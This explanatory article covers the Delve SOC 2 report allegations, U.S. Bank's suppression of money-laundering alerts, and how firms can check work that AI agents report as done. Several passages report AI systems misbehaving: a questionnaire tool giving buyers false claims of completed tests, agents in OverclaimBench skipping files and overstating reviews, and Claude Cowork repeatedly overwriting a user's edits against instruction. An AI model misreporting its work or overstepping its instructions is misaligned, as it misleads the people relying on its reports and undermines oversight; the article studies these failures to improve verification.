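Many companies also pay a software vendor to collect the evidence. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published the month before the accusations against Delve, acknowledges that these tools save work, because an auditor can pull data directly from a client's systems instead of asking for dozens of screenshots. Most vendors are not CPA firms and can't give the opinion, so some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, that can.

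The vendor's customers are paying to get a clean report. If the vendor also decides whether their evidence is good enough, nobody involved has much reason to fail them. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* therefore warns auditors about vendors that set the audit fee or deadline, charge for access to evidence, or supply a large share of the auditor's clients. An auditor may work with such a vendor only if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

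### What DeepDelver alleges

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. It went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025, according to *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). DeepDelver claims to work for a former Delve customer and to have investigated with people at other customers. They began investigating after someone anonymously emailed customers in December 2025 to say that Delve had left a spreadsheet with links to their reports open to the public.

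DeepDelver searched the text of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, most of them drafts, and found the same oddly worded sentence about software that scans devices in 493. This doesn't show that the whole reports match. The sentence comes from the part in which a company describes itself, and customers who accept a vendor's standard wording will end up with similar descriptions.

Identical test results are harder to explain, because the auditor is supposed to produce them separately for each client. DeepDelver alleges that some drafts contained the auditor's opinion, tests and results before the customer had supplied a description of the company. Someone had typed "g" as the company's name in a spreadsheet row that looks like a software test, and the matching draft included an independent auditor's report on "g". Another draft had one audit firm's name on the cover and a different firm's licence number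 inside.

DeepDelver compared a few of the drafts with the final versions and found no difference except the auditor's digital signature. An auditor could test everything and find that the draft was right, but that is unlikely to happen for hundreds of companies.

Other allegations concern the evidence. Delve's platform offered fill-in-the-blank minutes for board meetings, and DeepDelver's company completed them for a meeting that never took place. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve marked security training, laptop checks and background checks as passed for employees who had done none of them. The Type II report for DeepDelver's company recorded no exceptions in tests of its daily backups, independent directors and contractors' confidentiality agreements. According to DeepDelver, the company had no daily backups, no directors except the founders, and no contractors.

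The company spent about four hours, plus two hours per employee, getting the report. It later spent more than 200 hours doing the work properly.

DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's customers in the previous six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient, and that these firms approved reports without checking them. DeepDelver also describes the firms as Indian businesses with little more than mailboxes in the US, and reports that a Gradient director offered to arrange two audits for less than $2,000 in total. An auditor's location doesn't show whether it did the tests, and a low price is only weak evidence that it didn't. The firms' working papers would be much better evidence. Development Corporate, a business blog, reports that Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve.

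### What Delve says

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects the central accusation. Delve describes itself as an automation platform that gathers information and gives auditors access to it. It says licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final reports, and that customers may choose an auditor from Delve's network or bring their own. Infinity Compliance quotes the company as saying, "We have never signed an audit report."

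That could be true even if DeepDelver is right that Delve wrote the conclusions and the auditors signed them. It matters more who filled in the test results. Delve says that reports overlap because many customers use the same standard controls, and that the auditors supply the templates. This explains identical lists of controls well, but not identical results, unless the auditors' templates came with the results already filled in. In that case, the auditors would be at least as much to blame as Delve.

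The order of events is also a problem for Delve, which says customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. A draft at that stage could reasonably list the tests the auditor plans to do, but it shouldn't contain results.

Delve's answer on the board minutes is stronger. Delve calls them starting points that customers must review and change, and the text DeepDelver reproduces supports this. That text is mostly a list of topics, such as "Review of key financial metrics", with gaps for the action items and the date of the next meeting. A company that had held a meeting could use it honestly. DeepDelver's company submitted it without holding one, so the company created the false record, although DeepDelver says Delve's staff encouraged customers to accept the defaults. The template defence does not cover the allegation that Delve marked employees' checks as passed.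 Delve has answered that only with a general denial that it fakes evidence.

Delve's tone changed about two weeks later, when Kaushik apologized to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halting any automation that touched the audit process. These changes address the weaknesses that DeepDelver described, but none of this is an admission, since a company under this much pressure might drop its auditors even if they had done nothing wrong.

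In the same statement, Kaushik blamed the leak on an attacker who bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied its data and used it in a smear campaign. Kaushik had earlier told customers that human error made the spreadsheet public. Both accounts could be true if the attacker found a file that Delve had exposed by mistake. Neither shows that the documents are forgeries, and Kaushik calls the spreadsheet Delve's own. The accusation of cherry-picking is fair for some of the screenshots but less so for the counts across all 494 reports, which DeepDelver published so that others could repeat the counts.

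### How much of this was AI?

If DeepDelver is right, a simple script that copied a company's name into a template could have produced most of the false statements. Development Corporate describes further leaked screenshots that appear to show an internal tool called "Selin's Report Generator", which wouldn't have needed a language model.

AI appears in two parts of DeepDelver's account. One is a tool Delve offered for answering the long security questionnaires that large buyers often send suppliers. The tool answered about 70% of the questions for DeepDelver's company, using the company's written policies, which came from Delve's templates and described things the company didn't have. As a result, the tool's answers to a potential buyer stated that the company regularly practised restoring its backups and had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a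 system. Neither had happened, according to DeepDelver. If so, these were false completion claims, even though they matched the policies. A policy describes what a company has decided to do, so the tool could not determine from it whether anyone had done the work.

Kaushik cites the same 70% as proof that the product contains useful AI, but the figure only measures the share of questions the tool answered, whether or not the answers were true.

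Delve's platform also had a chatbot to help customers with their tasks. DeepDelver writes that more than half the time, it warned that the evidence in the platform was insufficient. A better agent might have produced better documents, but the chatbot's warning was apparently right, and the company went ahead anyway and passed its audit.

The auditor's signature is supposed to protect the buyer in this situation. An auditor who had asked to see the penetration test would have discovered that there wasn't one, whether a person, a script or an AI agent had reported it as done. Pawlicki believes a boilerplate report has no value when the person who signed it took no part in the work.

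One report in DeepDelver's collection suggests that an auditor can make a difference. Lovable, a software company, used Delve but had a different auditor, Prescient. DeepDelver found the same template text in Lovable's description of itself, but Prescient's tests and conclusions seemed specific to Lovable. DeepDelver still criticizes the report because Lovable claimed some protections that Prescient never tested. A buyer could at least identify these by comparing the description with the list of tests.

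### What a reader could have noticed

DeepDelver found that all 259 Type II reports in the leak gave the same reasons why the auditor could not test the same four controls. The last row of the table covers a different problem, which DeepDelver alleges was present in every Type II report that went through Accorp.

| What the reports contained | Could it be true? | What a buyer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
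| No security incidents, so no test of the response to them | Yes, for a small company over three months | The incident log |
| No significant changes among key staff | Yes, but the company's website may contradict it | Organization charts from the start and end of the period |
| Insurance against cyberattacks not tested, because there were no attacks | No, because a company either has a policy or doesn't | The insurance policy |
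| No customers left, so no test of whether the company deletes their data | Yes, for a young company | A list of closed accounts |
| Management claims all five areas, but the auditor tested only security | No | A corrected report |

Three of the five are plausible in a single report and become suspicious only when they appear in all 259. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about two in a million. This is good evidence that nobody had yet looked at the individual companies. It doesn't prove that the final versions were false, because many of the reports were drafts that an auditor might still have corrected.

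Most buyers can't compare the reports of different Delve customers, because SOC 2 reports are confidential. A hospital sees its payroll company's report but not those of Delve's other customers. A bank with hundreds of suppliers could compare the reports it receives, but only if the staff who file them also read them. In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large buyers didn't open the report and only recorded that it existed.

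Anyone who read the tests closely could have seen, without any comparison, that the stated reason had nothing to do with insurance, or that four of the five promised areas had no tests. A reader can also look up the auditor. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), an accounting firm's guide, points to an AICPA database that shows when other accountants last reviewed a firm's work, and suggests asking whether the auditor has a relationship with the software vendor.

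Corporate Compliance Insights describes a Type II report as confirmation that particular controls worked during a particular period, so even a genuine report doesn't cover other controls or what happened afterwards. Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, recommends using the report to start a conversation with the supplier about its risks.

### What has happened since March

Y Combinator asked Delve to leave. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, cited a breakdown of trust, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that Kocalar described the departure as "parting ways".

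Some buyers stopped accepting the reports and required suppliers with documents from Delve to get independent verification (Corporate Compliance Insights). LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting programs to AI models, decided to repeat its certification with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and to find its own auditor (Simplify's *Delve Technologies*).

Delve offered all its customers a free second audit and a free penetration test. A new audit can show whether a company's controls work now, but it can't easily show that they worked during the period covered by the old report, which buyers may already have relied on. Delve also promised that the new auditors would be "AICPA-accredited". The Journal of Accountancy gives a similar phrase, "AICPA-approved", as an example of a misleading credential.

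In spring 2026 hackers compromised LiteLLM's software, and Mercor, the company behind the APEX-Accounting test of bookkeeping agents, said it was affected. Mercor's contractors filed at least five lawsuits over the exposure of their personal data, and one of them seeks to hold Delve liable along with LiteLLM and others, according to *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* (Newsham and Rollet, 2026). The contractors would probably have to show that Delve's work contributed to the breach, which could be difficult because companies with good SOC 2 reports also get hacked.

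The AICPA announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name. It can discipline members who failed to follow professional standards and refer unlicensed firms to the state boards that regulate accountants. The AICPA doesn't license software vendors, and its notice concerns the auditors' conduct.

The Delve dispute has also changed how accountants review one another's SOC 2 work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA warned reviewers in May 2026 that examining a single file is often not enough. If a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may compare about five reports from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer may conclude that the work did not meet professional standards.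 This check is well suited to what DeepDelver describes, because a templated report can look fine until it is compared with another, but it works only on firms that take part in peer review.

The AICPA is also taking comments until mid-January on changes to the SOC 2 criteria, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Better criteria would help careful auditors but would not affect those who sign reports without testing.

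### What a customer who passed on the report may face

A payroll company that bought a faulty report and sent it to the hospital can't put all the blame on Delve or the auditor, because its own management signed the statement that the description was accurate. DeepDelver warns Delve's customers that their own clients could hold them liable. Whether a claim would succeed depends on the contract and on what the company knew. If the contract promised daily backups and there were none, the company may have broken it even if it believed the report. To prove fraud, the hospital would generally also have to show that the company knew the report was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

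A clean SOC 2 report does not show that a company complies with privacy law. A US company that handles health records must protect them under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. A company that handles Europeans' personal data must comply with the GDPR, whose fines can reach 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. A company that lacks the safeguards these laws require can be penalized even if it believed its auditor.

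A company that has read the allegations and keeps sending out its old report without checking whether the backups exist will find it harder to argue later that it was deceived. DeepDelver's own company had this problem before the story became public. Its staff saw that the AI tool had given a buyer false answers, and by DeepDelver's account they "kept our mouths shut" because they wanted the sale. When buyers asked for the penetration test itself, the company had nothing to send and lost several deals.

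## Money-laundering alerts: a cleared queue and what it missed

A bank has to show its regulators that it looks for money laundering, and much of its evidence is a list of alerts that staff have closed. For years U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the US, kept that list short by limiting how many alerts its software could produce. People set those limits, and no AI agent was involved. The bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, accepted these facts in 2018, whereas the allegations against Delve are disputed.

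### From a transaction to a report

Suppose a florist's account usually receives about $3,000 a week. One month it takes in $40,000 in cash, and the florist wires most of it to a company abroad. The bank's monitoring software checks transactions against fixed rules, such as one for large cash deposits followed by a wire. It may also score how unusual each transaction is for that customer. If a transaction matches a rule or scores above a cut-off, the software creates an alert.

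An alert is only a reason to look. An investigator reads the account's history, finds out who sent and received the money, and may ask the customer's banker to explain it. If the foreign company is a flower wholesaler and its invoices match the wires, the investigator records this and closes the alert. If nobody can explain the money, the bank probably has to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, even if it can't prove a crime. According to the statement of facts that U.S. Bancorp agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose.

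"Closed" is therefore a claim that someone has finished examining the transactions and found nothing to report. The queue is clear once staff have closed or reported every alert, and a regulator who sees an empty queue will tend to assume that the bank has looked at whatever was suspicious. But a bank can also empty its queue by closing alerts too early or by preventing them from appearing, both of which happened at U.S. Bank.

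### How U.S. Bank kept the queue short

U.S. Bank began using a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace in 2004. On the vendor's recommendation, it set the system's transaction scoring to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, regardless of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. The bank also ran 22 alert rules and capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most.

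Staff did not read some of the alerts that the software did produce. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (some perhaps counted twice) triggered alerts for wire transfers, and staff reviewed fewer than 100. Another setting blocked new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a limited review of three rules found that this setting had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

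The bank set these limits to match its staffing levels. It had 25 to 30 investigators for much of the period, and it acknowledged in internal documents as early as 2005 that staffing increasingly determined the number of alerts.

The bank also knew roughly what it was missing. From at least 2007, investigators sampled activity just below the alert limits and examined it as if it had produced alerts. By October 2009 they had tested 47 items, and 17 had led to a SAR. The memo reporting this gave the rate as 26%, though 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported SAR rates of 30% to 80% over the past year for the four rules tested, and FinCEN puts the average at 50%.

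Staff wanted to lower the cut-offs, but the bank had too few investigators for the additional alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the tests instead. The minutes recorded a different reason, that most customers identified in the tests would eventually cross the cut-off and be reviewed anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, and fewer than half of the customers in it crossed the cut-off. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason partly because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, might ask to see them.

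A new manager then ordered staff to stop limiting the number of scored alerts. In February 2013 they replaced the limit with a score cut-off, set to still produce about 500 alerts a month. The bank could then have truthfully said that it no longer capped those alerts.

During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank had given the OCC its monthly alert targets and some test results, but it had not disclosed that staffing determined the alert limits. The figures may well have been accurate. In the terms used for AI agents, this was mainly an undisclosed gap, since the bank reported on the alerts it had worked but not on the ones its limits had prevented.

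The OCC had recommended an independent check of the software, which might have exposed the gap. Instead, the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation himself. He asked a colleague to review it and acknowledge having done so, which would put a second name in the file without an independent check. He assured the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything".

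### What the bank had missed and what it paid

The OCC's 2015 consent order required the bank to review past transactions. The bank reanalysed six months of activity without the old limits, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late SARs, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late SARs to alert suppression. Most of the others came from different failings, such as not monitoring Western Union transfers by people without accounts at the bank.

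About one in eleven of the new alerts led to a report, a far smaller share than in the earlier tests. The two rates are consistent because the tests sampled activity just below the cut-offs, where suspicious transactions are likely to be most common, while the look-back covered much more. The test results were a good reason to lower the cut-offs, but they could not show how much suspicious activity lay further down.

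The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* describes two felony charges, which prosecutors agreed to drop after two years if the company complied with the agreement. U.S. Bancorp agreed to a $528 million penalty, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and $75 million paid to the OCC. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but counted payments to other agencies towards it, so the bank owed FinCEN a further $70 million. The total, including the Federal Reserve's penalty, was $613 million, according to *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018), a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

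Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, also agreed to pay a $450,000 penalty, the law firm Willkie (2020) reports. FinCEN found that subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping the alerts was dangerous. By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, compared with 32 investigators in 2012.

### An alert closed before the answers came

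One alert at U.S. Bank comes closer to a false completion claim. In April 2011, cash withdrawals triggered an alert on an account associated with the brother of Scott Tucker, who ran illegal payday-lending companies. The analyst found that the account had received a series of $50,000 payments from those companies and sent the branch a list of questions, with answers due by 2 June.

A branch employee replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". On 6 June the analyst passed the questions to another division, then, with a 30-day deadline approaching, closed the alert before anyone had answered the questions. Tucker's relationship manager replied on 7 June but didn't explain the cash.

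If "closed" meant that the bank had accounted for the withdrawals, the case file contradicted it. A check of the system's state would have found a closed alert and a form sent to the branch. A reviewer could see the problem only by noticing that the answers were missing or had arrived after the closure. A simple rule that blocks closure while a required answer is outstanding could prevent this mistake, though staff under pressure might then accept a useless answer.

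Proper answers might have led the bank to Tucker's companies sooner. The bank did not file a SAR about him until prosecutors served a subpoena in November 2013. A court convicted him in 2017.

### Agents in the queue

Banks now use AI agents for some of this work. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering, as Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports. Castellum.AI, a vendor, advertises agents that resolve up to 95% of alerts and cut review time by 83%, according to Cross (2026), in *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*. ("AML" stands for anti-money laundering.)

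Castellum.AI's alerts come from checking names against sanctions lists, lists of people in prominent public positions, and negative news. Many of these alerts concern an innocent person with a similar name, and a date of birth may be enough to close one. The explanation for the florist's $40,000 isn't on any list, so a high closure rate for name checks is little evidence of how well an agent would handle it.

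These figures also measure speed and volume, so an agent that closed every alert unread would resolve 100% of them almost instantly. Alloy's *The backlog that never shrinks* (2026), a vendor's sponsored webinar, promises to show how agents "clear backlogs" without extra staff, which is close to what U.S. Bank wanted in 2009.

By early 2026, US brokerage firms had begun to explore AI agents, including some for monitoring trading and money-laundering alerts, "with varying levels of human oversight", according to Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. Ruppert is an executive at FINRA, the industry body that regulates those firms. Castellum.AI's product leaves the cases that need judgment to human analysts. If the agent also decides which cases those are, the analysts will not see the ones it wrongly classifies as easy.

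A December 2026 benchmark suggests that such mistakes would be common. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) describes how Bretton AI gave 14 models 79 alert investigations. To pass an investigation, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate the alert and leave an accurate record that could justify the decision. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43%. On complex cases with ten or more counterparties (the people and companies on the other side of the transactions), the average pass rate was 13%, and every model failed 24 of the cases.

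The models made the same decision as human analysts in 65% of attempts, but only 28% of attempts also met the standards for reasoning and records. More than half of the matching decisions therefore fell short of those standards. If an agent closes the florist's alert correctly but writes only "consistent with business activity", a reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the invoices or guessed.

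Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity. Missing an escalation is the more dangerous mistake, because a person normally reviews escalated alerts and can correct a false alarm, while a wrongly closed alert leaves the queue. Bretton AI sells AI services to banks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though perhaps less in publishing low scores. The benchmark also scores the models against human analysts' decisions, some of which may have been wrong.

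The benchmark did not use live alerts from a bank. Outsiders would struggle to find out about a real alert that an agent wrongly closed, because US law forbids banks from revealing whether they have filed a SAR. U.S. Bank's failures became public only after years of regulatory work.

### What supervisors expect

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank relies on a faulty or misused quantitative model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these technologies are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement specifically on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance.

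The new guidance covers validation and monitoring, the checks that U.S. Bank avoided. It isn't binding, and the agencies won't criticize a bank for departing from it. It also excludes fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory, so it might cover software that scores the florist's transactions, but not a simple rule that flags them or an agent that closes the alert.

Despite the exclusion, general expectations for risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of agents, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, also still applies. It requires banks to report suspicious transactions and to have an independent audit test their compliance programmes. To impose a civil penalty, FinCEN has to show only reckless disregard or wilful blindness. A bank that found its agent closing suspicious alerts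 and then stopped testing the agent would be in much the same position as U.S. Bank.

The three agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In June regulators were questioning banks about it but were not yet prescriptive, according to unnamed sources cited in The Financial Express. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have been more specific. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September that examiners may use.

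FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, gives brokerage firms more detailed suggestions about agents. It warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond their authority, and that their reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms decide where a person should oversee the agent and how to track its actions. For generative AI in general, it suggests keeping prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used. These suggestions are not new rules, but FINRA's existing rule on supervision applies whatever technology a firm uses.

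FINRA added to the list in its next report, published in December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists narrow access to systems, no access to trading, payments or account changes, detailed activity logs, and clear authority to shut an agent down. These limits would stop an agent from moving a customer's money but not from wrongly closing an alert, which requires only permission to read the account and change the alert's status. Activity logs are more useful here if someone reads them.

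European banking regulators are also scrutinizing AI agents, along with banks' cybersecurity and ability to recover from serious disruption (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Banks Are Embracing AI*). Britain's Financial Reporting Council, in its guidance for auditors, accepts less review of a tool that the firm has tested well. Banks should be careful about applying that approach to alerts, because the US reporting duty applies to each suspicious transaction.

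### Testing closed and suppressed alerts

A bank that uses an agent should test both the alerts the agent closes and the activity that never reached the agent. In an invented example, a bank's software produces 400 alerts in one month. An agent closes 360 of them and passes 40 to investigators, who file 25 suspicious activity reports (SARs). The dashboard shows no open alerts.

The bank first lists what no person has examined, including the 360 closed alerts, 600 transactions that scored just below the cut-off, and 90 alerts that the software suppressed because the same account had produced another in the past 90 days. It then draws a random sample from each group.

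Investigators review each sampled item using the original records. They don't see the agent's conclusion. They also don't know which group the item came from, because an investigator who knows that a transaction scored below the cut-off may expect it to be harmless. They decide whether the bank should have filed a report, and the bank extrapolates from the sample to all the items.

| Group | Items | Sampled | Should have led to a SAR | Estimate for the whole group |
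|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts the agent closed | 360 | 60 | 3 | 18 |
| Transactions just below the cut-off | 600 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
| Alerts suppressed by the 90-day rule | 90 | 30 | 6 | 18 |

The bank filed 25 reports and may have missed about 96. With samples this small, the true number could be much higher or lower. Still, about 78 of the estimated 96 never entered the queue, so a bank that tested only the agent's closures would have overlooked most of them.

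The bank now has to file the reports it missed and look for similar transactions. It should compare the three wrong closures with the agent's log. If the agent never opened the customer's invoices, the bank can require it to open them before closing an alert. That rule won't help if the agent read the invoices and misjudged them. In Bretton AI's test, errors of judgment accounted for at least 70% of the wrong decisions for 11 of the 14 models, so banks should expect many such errors.

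For the 60 transactions below the cut-off, the bank can lower the cut-off and test the next band down, repeating this until the samples produce few reports. The 90-day rule may need an exception for activity that differs from what caused the earlier alert. Whoever decides to leave a setting alone should record the real reason, and someone who doesn't run the system or its budget should review the decision. At U.S. Bank the tests worked, but managers stopped them because they did not want to pay for what the results required.

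### Would agents do better than overloaded staff?

U.S. Bank's history also supports using agents. The bank capped its alerts because it had too few investigators. An agent could have done a first review of all 57,000 customers in the June 2013 wire report instead of fewer than 100. It would not risk losing a commission by offending a valuable customer, and it can apply the same checklist to every alert, however late in the day. Even an agent that missed a third of the suspicious cases might have found far more than the bank did.

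But agents can also cut corners when there is a lot of work, as they did in OverclaimBench. And if the checklist is wrong, applying it consistently helps criminals, who can use the same gap repeatedly once they find it.

Bretton AI's results can't settle the argument, because the agent was graded against the human analysts' answers and the analysts themselves weren't scored. A fair test would be a blind comparison, as with medical coding, in which an agent and ordinary investigators handle the same past alerts, with the investigators under their usual workload and deadlines. Running the agent on each alert several times would show whether it is consistent. The bank could also check whether the agent or the investigators had closed alerts on customers who later became the subject of a subpoena, although many criminals never do.

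Even if the agent won, the benefit would depend on what the bank did with the time it saved. The bank could lower its cut-offs and investigate activity it used to ignore. If it kept the same cut-offs and employed fewer investigators, it would clear the same queue more cheaply but still miss everything below them.

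## How firms can check that reported work was done

Reviewing a sample of closed alerts can expose an agent's mistakes only after it has made them, but a firm can start checking before the agent does anything. For example, an accounting firm that has an agent reconcile its clients' bank accounts can limit what the agent may change, approve its plan, review its entries, test the finished ledger and redo some of the work. Each of these checks misses some errors that another would catch.

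### Permissions

An agent with read-only access can compare the bank statement with the ledger but can't post anything. It may still decide wrongly that the $845 is new income, but someone else has to make the entry. Ellen Choi of Edgefield Group, whose agent TARS prepared the mistaken refunds, won't let her agents change records or act alone until she trusts them to, and she told Accounting Today that she doesn't yet.

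Permissions work even when an agent ignores its instructions. Kacee Johnson of the AI Native Accounting Foundation found that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, kept replacing her edits to a file with its own earlier version. She told it to ask first and saved this as a permanent instruction, but it replaced her edits again in new sessions. Johnson now keeps her version separately or has the agent suggest changes in the chat.

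The audit firm Schellman tested an agent that could see more information than it needed and began to use irrelevant material. According to its chief executive, Avani Desai, the firm restricted the agent's access, gave it more specific instructions, and added human review where a mistake could do harm.

Restricting access requires little beyond the time to set it up, but a firm can restrict too much. An agent that can't see the unpaid invoices can't match the $845. Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't prevent false reports. A read-only agent can still report that it reviewed 40 contracts when it opened 30.

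### A plan before action

Byron Patrick, a product manager at the software company Karbon, asked an AI assistant to help organize his thoughts after a customer conversation. The assistant also created a shared document and drafted a message to his team. For most tasks, Patrick now requires the assistant to first list the steps it intends to take, in order.

For the bank account, the plan might be to compare the two records, enter any missing deposits as income and mark the account "reconciled". An accountant who reviews this plan for two minutes should notice that it doesn't include a search of the unpaid invoices. But the accountant can't tell from a plan whether the agent will follow it. The agents that skipped files in OverclaimBench could have written good plans to read them all.

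Some evidence suggests that people read plans more carefully than requests to approve single steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans. It also describes a test in which people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The share fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

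Anthropic published these figures to support a feature that lets software instead of people approve commands, and the commands came from programming, not bookkeeping. Still, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask an accountant for one decision on a plan instead of fifty on individual entries.

### Drafts that someone else posts

The agent can also prepare entries for a person to post. In QuickBooks, the small-business accounting software, the agent groups transactions it is very confident about under "Ready to post". Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* explains that the user can review these and post them all with one click. The agent posts some other matches itself, such as bills that the client paid through Intuit's service. The software marks automatically posted transactions with a "RULE" or "AUTO" badge.

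The badges let a reviewer find the entries that nobody approved, but they don't show whether those entries are right. The single click is convenient, but it lets someone post the $845 as income, along with 49 correct entries, without reading any of them.

A careful reviewer can catch a mistake that is visible in the draft. In *Humans*, an Accounting Today article on AI errors, Gina Montgomery of the accounting firm Armanino describes an AI system that ordered supplies for a medical organization and confused 20 boxes of gloves with 20 cases. A person noticed the error during a manual review.

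*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what isn't there. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft.

### Why reviewers approve wrong answers

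A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may accept it too easily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

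The researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures don't predict how a real product would perform. But an accountant whose agent made no mistakes last month is in much the same position as a radiologist who has read the study's first ten mammograms.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a wrong score of 5 out of 10. A list showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the right score. When the student deserved 8, the teachers' own marks were off by 22% more on average if they believed an AI system had given the 5 than if they believed a colleague had. When the student deserved 2, the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance.

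Even the teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score were off by about 1.4 points on average. So part of the problem is that people defer to any answer they have already seen, and an AI label can make them defer more.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. An accounting program that posts an entry with one click but requires filling in six fields to change it discourages corrections in the same way.

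Other studies are more encouraging. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-trust, or none, when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Several of the studies that did find over-trust used online workers who had little reason to be careful. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court cases caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its advice made them more accurate overall, even counting the mistakes they missed.

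Experience seems to help accountants check an AI's work. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, reports that in the Stanford–MIT study of AI bookkeeping tools, senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its entries, even those flagged as uncertain. A firm that gives the review to its most junior employee because the agent has "already done the work" is therefore probably making a mistake.

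Forming an independent view first, as the FRC suggests, may help, but simply requiring more review may not. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checks can use up scarce time and "become ceremonial", or make people more attached to a mistaken initial view.

### Looking at the record

A state check avoids some of these problems by testing the ledger directly, but it has to test the right condition. For the $845 deposit, it must look for a matching unpaid invoice as well as a difference of zero.

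Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, measured what such a check adds. Agents running on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did tasks in which the software sometimes confirmed a change that had not happened, or reported a failure when the change had gone through. Each task ran in two versions with the same model and the same fault, but the agent could look up the real result before reporting in only one of them. Wang then compared the agent's final claim with the records.

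The state check reduced incorrect final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 matched pairs. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 points for Qwen. There was no reduction for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors. A firm still needs to check GPT-5.6 Sol's work, because it rarely admitted its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. An agent that reports cautiously when a program's reply is doubtful can apparently still be careless in reporting how many files it has read.

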